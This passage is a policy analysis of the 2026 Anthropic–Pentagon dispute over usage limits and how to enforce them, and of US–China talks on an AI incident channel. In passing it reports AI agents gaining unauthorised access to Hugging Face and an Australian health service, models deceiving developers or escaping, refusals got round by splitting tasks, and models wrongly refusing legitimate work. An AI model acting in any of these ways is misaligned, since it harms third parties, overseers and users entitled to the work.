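The Pentagon's main argument is the democratic one that voters choose the president who commands the armed forces but do not elect the head of an AI company. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, accepts that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but objects when a supplier of a critical system reserves control over lawful military uses.

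Private suppliers can end up making military decisions, as Elon Musk did in 2022 when he declined a Ukrainian request to switch on his Starlink satellite service around Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Michael feared something similar from Anthropic. He testified that at a meeting in December 2025 its leaders said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for permission to cross one of the two limits. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy. Still, requiring a phone call during an attack would be unworkable, and the Pentagon was right to object if Anthropic proposed this.

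Anthropic defends the two limits on different grounds. It says that today's models can't carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and a mistake could kill the wrong people. Anthropic built the models, so it is in a good position to make this claim. Such a limit is like an aircraft's maximum speed, which the manufacturer sets without trying to command the air force. The claim is also testable and may stop being true as models improve.

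The surveillance limit is partly about reliability too, because Anthropic thinks Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. But the company also argues that AI allows kinds of surveillance that lawmakers did not anticipate when they wrote existing law, and it calls domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). These are political judgments, so the objection that elected officials should make them is stronger here, although voters can't hold officials to account for a secret programme.

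A Pentagon spokesman said in February that the department had no interest in either use, according to WFMD, a local radio station. If so, promising to avoid both would seem to restrict the department little. The department could reply that a phrase like "mass surveillance" is vague enough to cast doubt on ordinary intelligence work, and that granting one supplier an exception would encourage others to ask for their own. Those are fair reasons to define the terms narrowly, and perhaps even to buy from someone else.

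It doesn't justify the designation. Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so the Pentagon could have avoided Anthropic's terms by switching. A company should be free to set conditions on the sale of its product, and a customer should be free to reject them. But if a supplier can lose the rest of its military business for refusing the customer's terms, the two sides are no longer bargaining on anything like equal terms.

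### Three ways to hold a limit

A developer can write a limit into the contract, train it into the model, or keep control of the computers that run the model.

| Method | What the developer can detect | Who can override it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contract wording | Very little on a classified network, unless an insider reports a breach | The customer, by ignoring the words or reinterpreting them | The contract expires, or the customer changes supplier |
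| Model behaviour | Nothing directly, though the model may refuse a request | Users who disguise the purpose of a task | The customer gets a retrained model or a rival's |
| Control over deployment | Requests and patterns of use, if its staff have access | The developer, or a government that orders it to keep the service running | The customer moves the work to computers it controls |

How well contract limits work depends heavily on the customer's honesty. Anthropic can't read the Pentagon's prompts to Claude. The military version includes a monitor that gives prompts a risk score, but Anthropic can't see the scores and the monitor can't block anything. The expected penalty for breaking the promise (D) is therefore close to zero.

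The Pentagon could have agreed to the limits and then ignored them, so it is a little surprising that it fought them so hard. Hegseth may have objected to the principle. A contract can also constrain the military when the supplier isn't watching, because military lawyers read it and an employee who sees a breach may report it.

The risk scores could make such a promise easier to check. A reviewer with a security clearance could examine them and tell Anthropic only whether the Pentagon had kept to the limits. This would resemble the inspections in Coe and Vaynman's model that reveal only compliance. The reviewer would need to be independent, and the Pentagon's inspector general may not be independent enough, since Trump dismissed the last one in January 2025. Someone would also have to show that the scores can identify the forbidden uses.

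A limit trained into the model works even on a network that the developer can't access. But the model has only the information its user provides. An analyst could divide a surveillance project into small jobs, such as matching names or sorting addresses, that would each look harmless. The model may also refuse legitimate work, as happened at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. If it wrongly refused one request in 10,000 and the military made a million requests a day, it would wrongly refuse 100 a day, possibly including urgent ones.

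Controlling deployment is the strongest method, because the developer may be able to see a forbidden use and stop it. It also gives the developer the power the Pentagon fears most. *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a presidential memorandum in June required suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling, degrading or modifying a model that the military depends on. A developer in OpenAI's position might therefore detect a forbidden use and still need the government's permission to stop it.

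Together, the two rulings would lead a cautious lawyer to advise a developer to choose the weakest method, which is to put its limits in the contract and make sure it has no way of enforcing them. Lin rejected the Pentagon's fears largely because Anthropic couldn't interfere with Claude after delivery, while Katsas upheld the exclusion largely because he thought Anthropic could enforce its limits through training.

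### Whether refusal changed policy or only the supplier

So far, Anthropic's refusal has mostly led the Pentagon to change suppliers. Constantin reports that by September the Pentagon had moved about 90 percent of its classified AI work away from Anthropic and expected to move the rest within weeks. The rule on "any lawful use" stayed in place, and the June memorandum left suppliers with less control than before.

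In 2018, Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon project that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google then let its contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued the project with other companies, including Palantir, and Google dropped its promise in 2025.

The dispute may have influenced OpenAI's terms somewhat, since OpenAI strengthened its wording on surveillance within days. Public criticism probably contributed more to this change than the Pentagon's loss of Claude, because the Pentagon had already found a replacement. But few people would have paid attention to the wording of a military software contract without Anthropic's refusal.

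The government also found it hard to do without Anthropic entirely. In April the White House was discussing how to work with the company on its new Mythos model, and news reports said the National Security Agency had begun using it. A developer has more bargaining power when its model is clearly better than the alternatives, because a customer can easily replace a company that refuses its terms if other models are about as good.

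If every leading developer refused the same two uses, the Pentagon would have nobody else to buy from. As in a stag hunt, each developer might be willing to refuse if the others did, but would lose a valuable customer by refusing alone. But an agreement among them could lead to antitrust lawsuits, and Hegseth has already shown that he would consider compelling developers to comply.

Refusing was expensive enough to be evidence of Anthropic's intentions. The company estimated that the full set of measures could cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars, and more than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. By Kydd's standard, this is a much more informative signal than signing a pledge, since a company that cared little about the limits would probably have given them up. Anthropic also gained public standing. *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*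 (Foretek, 2026) reports that former CIA director Leon Panetta and a group of Catholic theologians were among those who supported its request for a rehearing. But Anthropic can't have known in advance that this would make up for the losses.

The limit on autonomous weapons might have survived, and made more room for safety work, if it had been written to end once a model met a reliability standard. The two sides could have agreed on the standard and let independent testers measure Claude against it. The Pentagon would then have had a reason to fund reliability research, and Anthropic would have given up a permanent veto in exchange for evidence of reliability. Hegseth might have rejected this too, but it would have been harder to describe as a company dictating how the military fights.

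Testing can't settle how far a government should be allowed to watch its own citizens. Congress is better placed than a supplier to set that limit, because a law would bind the Pentagon whichever model it bought. European developers are no better protected, because the EU's AI Act doesn't cover systems used only for military purposes. A bill in the US Senate would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report incidents. Those reports could expose dangerous failures, but a surveillance system that worked as its users intended might never produce an incident to report.

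## American and Chinese agreements on AI incidents and military use

The United States and China have made each other only modest promises about AI, partly because neither government could take the other to court if a deal broke down, the way Anthropic could with the Pentagon. They have agreed to hold a dialogue, to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, and to keep people in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. American officials also describe a broader agreement on military AI, but the Chinese government hasn't confirmed it.

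### From Geneva to Shenzhen

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met near San Francisco in November 2023 and agreed that their governments would discuss AI. Officials held the first talks in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans complained about Chinese misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions on their technology. The two sides issued no joint statement and never held a second round.

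In Lima on 16 November 2024, the two presidents "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments published the statement in nearly identical words. They didn't define human control or set up any way to check compliance.

Donald Trump took up the subject again when he visited Beijing in May 2026. A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said afterwards that the presidents had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and that their governments would start a formal dialogue, according to the South China Morning Post (2026). The two leaders also endorsed a relationship of "strategic stability". Liu (2026), a China specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, compared the two governments' accounts and found that the governments meant different things by stability, which she called "a mutually useful ambiguity".

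The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, proposed an alert system for AI incidents to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that chip export controls were not part of the talks. Four days later, just before his summit with Xi in Washington, Trump said that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China did too. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ [Department of Justice]!", according to Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026). At the White House that day, Xi described China's position differently, saying both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*.

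After the summit, each government published a list of results. In the White House list, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), the two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and would hold the next exchange "by November 2026". They also agreed to set up "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". The Chinese list, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs as *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), has almost the same sentences with "AI" in place of "SI". The match suggests that officials from both countries negotiated the wording, so the channel is a firmer commitment than anything either president has announced since.

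Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions, and Trump told reporters that they would create "joint guardrails" for AI. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), which gives Beijing's account, reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Xinhua doesn't report that Trump agreed to this.

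| Claim | Washington's account | Beijing's account |
|---|---|---|
| Human control of nuclear decisions (2024) | Yes | Yes |
| AI dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Yes | Yes |
| "Super intelligence" as the agreed term (September 2026) | Yes | Not in its list of results |
| Human involvement in major military action (November 2026) | Bessent, in a television interview | Human control of AI in general, with no mention of military use |
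| "Joint guardrails" (November 2026) | Trump, at a press conference | Not in its account of the meeting |

### What the military promise would require

Bessent's wording changed within a single interview. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that people should take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", then that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The first version would apply to a drone choosing which truck to hit, while the second would allow a general to approve an invasion and leave every later choice of target to machines.

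*O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech news report from Centrum.cz, also raises the question of whether a commander would have to confirm each strike or only the operation as a whole. Nobody has answered it. In *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, Udinmwen (2026) wrote on 28 November that neither government had explained how the promise would work.

Bessent's account of the conversation may be accurate, but a remark that Xi didn't contradict in a one-hour meeting isn't a Chinese commitment. Before the summit, Bessent had listed human authority over important decisions as a topic the United States expected to raise, but China's public summary of the planned talks didn't include it. Although the 2024 nuclear statement is much narrower, each government can quote the other's own text.

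### Beijing's stated position

In its own documents, China has for years called for both human control of AI and an end to limits on its access to technology. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 urges major powers to be prudent with military AI. It also opposes the use of technological monopolies and "unilateral coercive measures" to disrupt the AI supply chain, a clear reference to American export controls.

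In these documents, "human control" allows a good deal of autonomy. In a 2022 paper for United Nations talks on autonomous weapons, China called weapons unacceptable if they combined several features, including that nobody can stop them once they have started. It accepted highly autonomous weapons that people can suspend at any time. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is similarly permissive, so both armed forces could probably endorse a general promise of human control without changing their plans.

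Beijing has also gained recognition from the talks. In May, the relationship was to rest on "fairness and reciprocity", according to The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By September both governments had added "respect" before those words. Los Angeles Times' *Visit Chalks Out Path to More Stability*, a supplement from Chinese state media, quotes Foreign Minister Wang Yi as saying that respect includes each side's "core interests and major concerns", and that fairness rules out seeking "unilateral absolute advantage". Bessent didn't accept this reading of fairness, since he said in November that the United States "must stay ahead" in AI. But Chinese diplomats can now cite an American document when they object to export controls.

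### What an incident channel needs

The channel is a confidence-building measure, meant to prevent misunderstanding without limiting what either country builds. The basic danger is that an AI agent from one country damages something in the other, and the victim mistakes the accident for an attack. OpenAI already had an accident of this kind in a friendly country in June 2026, when one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal exercise.

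A warning has to start with the company whose model caused the incident. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI says it learned only on 20 July that they were probably responsible. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the American government would have had nothing to tell China for a week. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA, an American government broadcaster, that both countries would first need to make major AI companies report serious incidents at home.

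Neither the United States nor China has a complete system for reporting AI incidents quickly to its national government. California's and New York's laws require reports to state officials, which may arrive days after an incident. Chinese rules in force since November 2025 require network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents within hours, but they weren't written for AI agents and may not cover a model that deceives its developer without breaking into anything.

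The governments then need a threshold for notifying each other of incidents. Triolo suggests that an autonomous agent's unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country could trigger a notice. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The Australian case would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's, since OpenAI found no evidence that its model had reached individual patients' records. A low threshold produces earlier and more frequent warnings, but officials who receive too many will stop reading them carefully.

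Handling AI incidents also requires staff on duty. Triolo thinks dedicated technical staff could work in the existing AI safety institutions, but neither CAISI nor any Chinese agency is well prepared for this. The United States and the Soviet Union had a better arrangement for nuclear matters. In 1988 they opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers in Washington and Moscow, where staff handled arms control notifications around the clock.

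Protecting sensitive information is harder, because a useful warning may describe a security flaw the agent exploited, and the other government could then exploit the same flaw elsewhere. The warning may also reveal what an unreleased model can do. Triolo expects the channel's survival to depend on how well the two sides protect such information. The first notice could cover only when the incident began, which systems it affected, whether the agent is still running and how to block it.

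Finally, the recipient has to know what to do. For example, it might agree not to retaliate for a few hours while the sender tries to shut the agent down. Melanie Sisson, also at Brookings, says that both leaders should be told quickly if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure.

Almost none of this is public. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported just before the Shenzhen meeting that the two governments hadn't said who would staff the channel, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. They haven't published rules for protecting information either. Some of these details may exist privately, and a few should remain confidential. But companies can't know which incidents to report until the governments tell them the threshold.

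### What silence would mean

A poorly designed channel could make a crisis worse, because the victim will take the lack of a warning as evidence of an attack. Suppose an American AI agent has disabled a Chinese hospital's computers, and officials in Beijing think it equally likely that this was an accident or an attack. Suppose also that Washington would report 80 percent of accidents and falsely report 30 percent of attacks as accidents.

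If a notice arrives, the chance that the incident was an attack falls from 50 to 27 percent. If none arrives, it rises to 78 percent, so an honest government that hasn't heard from its own company would look guilty.

If companies report so slowly that Washington can warn Beijing of only 40 percent of accidents, the chance of an attack is 43 percent after a notice and 54 percent after silence, so Beijing learns very little from the channel. This assumes that officials in Beijing know how slowly American companies report. If they still believe that Washington reports 80 percent of accidents, they will wrongly treat its silence as strong evidence of an attack. The two governments should therefore tell each other which incidents they can't see, as well as which ones they promise to report.

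### Hotlines that worked

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, messages between Washington and Moscow took hours to arrive. The two governments agreed on a direct line in June 1963 and opened it that August. It was a teletype link on which each side wrote in its own language, which gave translators time to work carefully. Operators tested the line every hour.

The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, used the hotline between Moscow and Washington on 5 June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its neighbours. Three days later Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*. President Johnson used the hotline to explain why American aircraft were flying towards the ship, so that Moscow wouldn't think the United States was joining the war.

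In 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union promised to use such links to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that involved a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. This agreement is the closest precedent for the AI channel, and it set a threshold for notification from the start.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 dealt with smaller dangers. American and Soviet warships had been harassing each other for years, and in May 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required ships to keep clear of each other, use agreed signals and avoid simulating attacks. It also required the navies to exchange information about incidents and meet every year to review them.

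The agreement didn't limit the size of either fleet or where it could sail. But it lasted through the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the collapse of the Soviet Union, probably in part because naval officers could settle complaints in private at the annual meetings and each navy wanted the other to behave predictably.

### Calls that went unanswered

American officials have repeatedly failed to reach Chinese leaders in a crisis. After American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, President Clinton tried to telephone President Jiang Zemin, who didn't take a call for nearly a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and landed on Hainan island, and American diplomats spent hours trying to reach anyone in authority.

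In 2008 the two defence ministries agreed to set up their own telephone link. But after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. His ministry later said that Washington hadn't created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The two countries also held regular talks on safety at sea, partly inspired by the American–Soviet ones. Beijing cancelled them in August 2022 because of a visit to Taiwan by the speaker of the US House of Representatives.

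The equipment worked in all these cases. Beijing tends to grant military contact when relations are good and withdraw it in protest when they are bad, whereas Washington and Moscow wanted their hotline mostly for bad times. Chinese officers may also need political permission to speak to Americans in a crisis, which takes time.

The Soviet and American navies both benefited from safety rules because their ships followed each other around the world. In contrast, American ships and aircraft patrol near China far more often than Chinese ones patrol near the United States. Chinese strategists have argued that safety rules would only encourage these patrols by making them less risky.

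AI incidents may be more symmetrical, because an agent from either country can end up in the other's networks. Bessent said in November that any AI-based attack comes from Chinese models, according to *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’* (Frudd, 2026), a repost of an Epoch Times article. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and one of its models entered the Australian service, so Washington might at first send more warnings than it receives, which would give Beijing a reason to keep the line open.

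These cases suggest that a written message is better than a telephone call, because it arrives even if nobody is allowed to answer. They also support testing the line often and promising to keep it running during disputes about other things. The September list from Beijing includes a plan for the two militaries to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". If the memorandum barred either side from suspending contact as a protest, it would directly address the failures of 2022 and 2023.

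### What each side could check

A country can sometimes check whether its rival reports incidents. If a Chinese hospital's engineers trace an intrusion to an American company's agent and no warning comes, Beijing knows that Washington either hid the incident or didn't know about it. But when an incident stays inside the developer's own country, there is no foreign victim to notice it. Cases where an agent escaped but was caught before it crossed a border could be both the most useful to hear about and the easiest to hide.

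Human involvement in military decisions is almost impossible to inspect. A command centre looks the same from outside whether an officer weighs each target or approves whatever the computer recommends. If a system proposed 1,000 targets in a ten-hour shift, one officer would have 36 seconds for each. The officer would take part in every decision, and there would be records to prove it, but the computer would in effect be choosing the targets.

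Leaders have their own reasons to keep the narrowest version of the promise, since no president wants a machine to start a war without his approval. The broader version would be harder to keep in combat, because drones that can act alone have an advantage when an enemy jams the signals between drones and their operators. Neither government could tell whether the other had let its drones act alone.

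Both countries could still make the promise more specific by stating which decisions need a named officer's approval and exchanging the rules they give their own forces. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June 2026 to preserve human accountability in American military AI, but Congress hasn't passed either. A domestic law would be better evidence of American intentions than an interview, because American officers could face consequences for breaking it. Current plans point towards more autonomy. On 30 September the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the military's use of AI and drones.

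### The chip rules of 16 November

Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' access to advanced American chips in data centres outside China. Earlier controls covered sales of the chips, but Chinese companies could still rent time on them abroad. Beijing threatened countermeasures the next day, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The rule also makes it harder for Washington to offer China rented computing time as a reward it could later withdraw.

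American officials see no contradiction between the talks and the export controls. Bessent said that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". China can still buy Nvidia's H200 chip with a licence, although Bessent said it had ordered few. Trump said after the summit that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and wouldn't mind selling it no chips at all, but worried that China would then make its own.

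The administration has also refused to let the talks lead to international rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, wrote in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026). In Shenzhen, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Within days he told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". These positions are compatible if he means that he would accept rules agreed between the two governments but not rules set by a world body. But he had also said in September that neither country wanted guardrails, so his statements are a poor guide to what his negotiators will accept.

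### What analysts expect of the talks

Sam Bresnick, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, would start by having each government explain which AI risks it sees and what it can do about them at home. He calls this "the low-hanging fruit". Sisson thinks even a modest agreement could be a foundation for more. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue that Washington and Beijing need to be in the habit of talking before a crisis comes. The unanswered calls support the case for such a habit, but they also show that Beijing can abandon it.

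Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the two countries can agree to, given their relationship. The United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so each has a reason to avoid commitments that might slow it down. He still sees value in dialogue as a way to understand the risks. *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026), from the conservative Heritage Foundation, similarly predicted after the May summit that the two sides would manage tensions without settling their main conflicts, and nothing since then contradicts either view.

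Sceptics worry that China will use safety talks to get export controls loosened. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai gave them some reason to worry by predicting that the dialogue would lean towards trade and make progress "pragmatically around export controls". The analysts expected this because Reuters had reported that trade negotiators now handled AI for both governments. Sheehan would walk away from the talks if Chinese officials tried to trade safety cooperation for looser controls.

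So far, though, the controls have become tighter. A subtler danger is that Washington might delay new restrictions to protect the next summit, which would give China extra time without anyone agreeing to it. The November rule is good evidence against this, because the Commerce Department could easily have waited a week. Some Chinese commentators, meanwhile, claimed in July that Washington had asked for the talks only because it feared losing the AI race (Asia Times, 2026).

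The trade talks could also put the AI channel at risk. The two countries' trade truce expires on 10 January 2027. On 30 November three American agencies warned companies about growing legal dangers in China, and Beijing accused Washington of double standards, according to Sky News Arabia's *الصين ترد على تحذير واشنطن لشركاتها قبيل قمة ميامي* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, and neither government had announced an AI agreement for the meeting.

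Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told The Straits Times that summits are valuable when they build institutions that can settle disputes without the presidents. By that measure, a working incident line with a published threshold would be more valuable than another joint promise. In July 2024 China suspended nuclear arms control talks to protest American weapons sales to Taiwan. If it now retaliates over the chip rules but continues the AI dialogue, that will be the best evidence yet that it wants the channel for its own sake.
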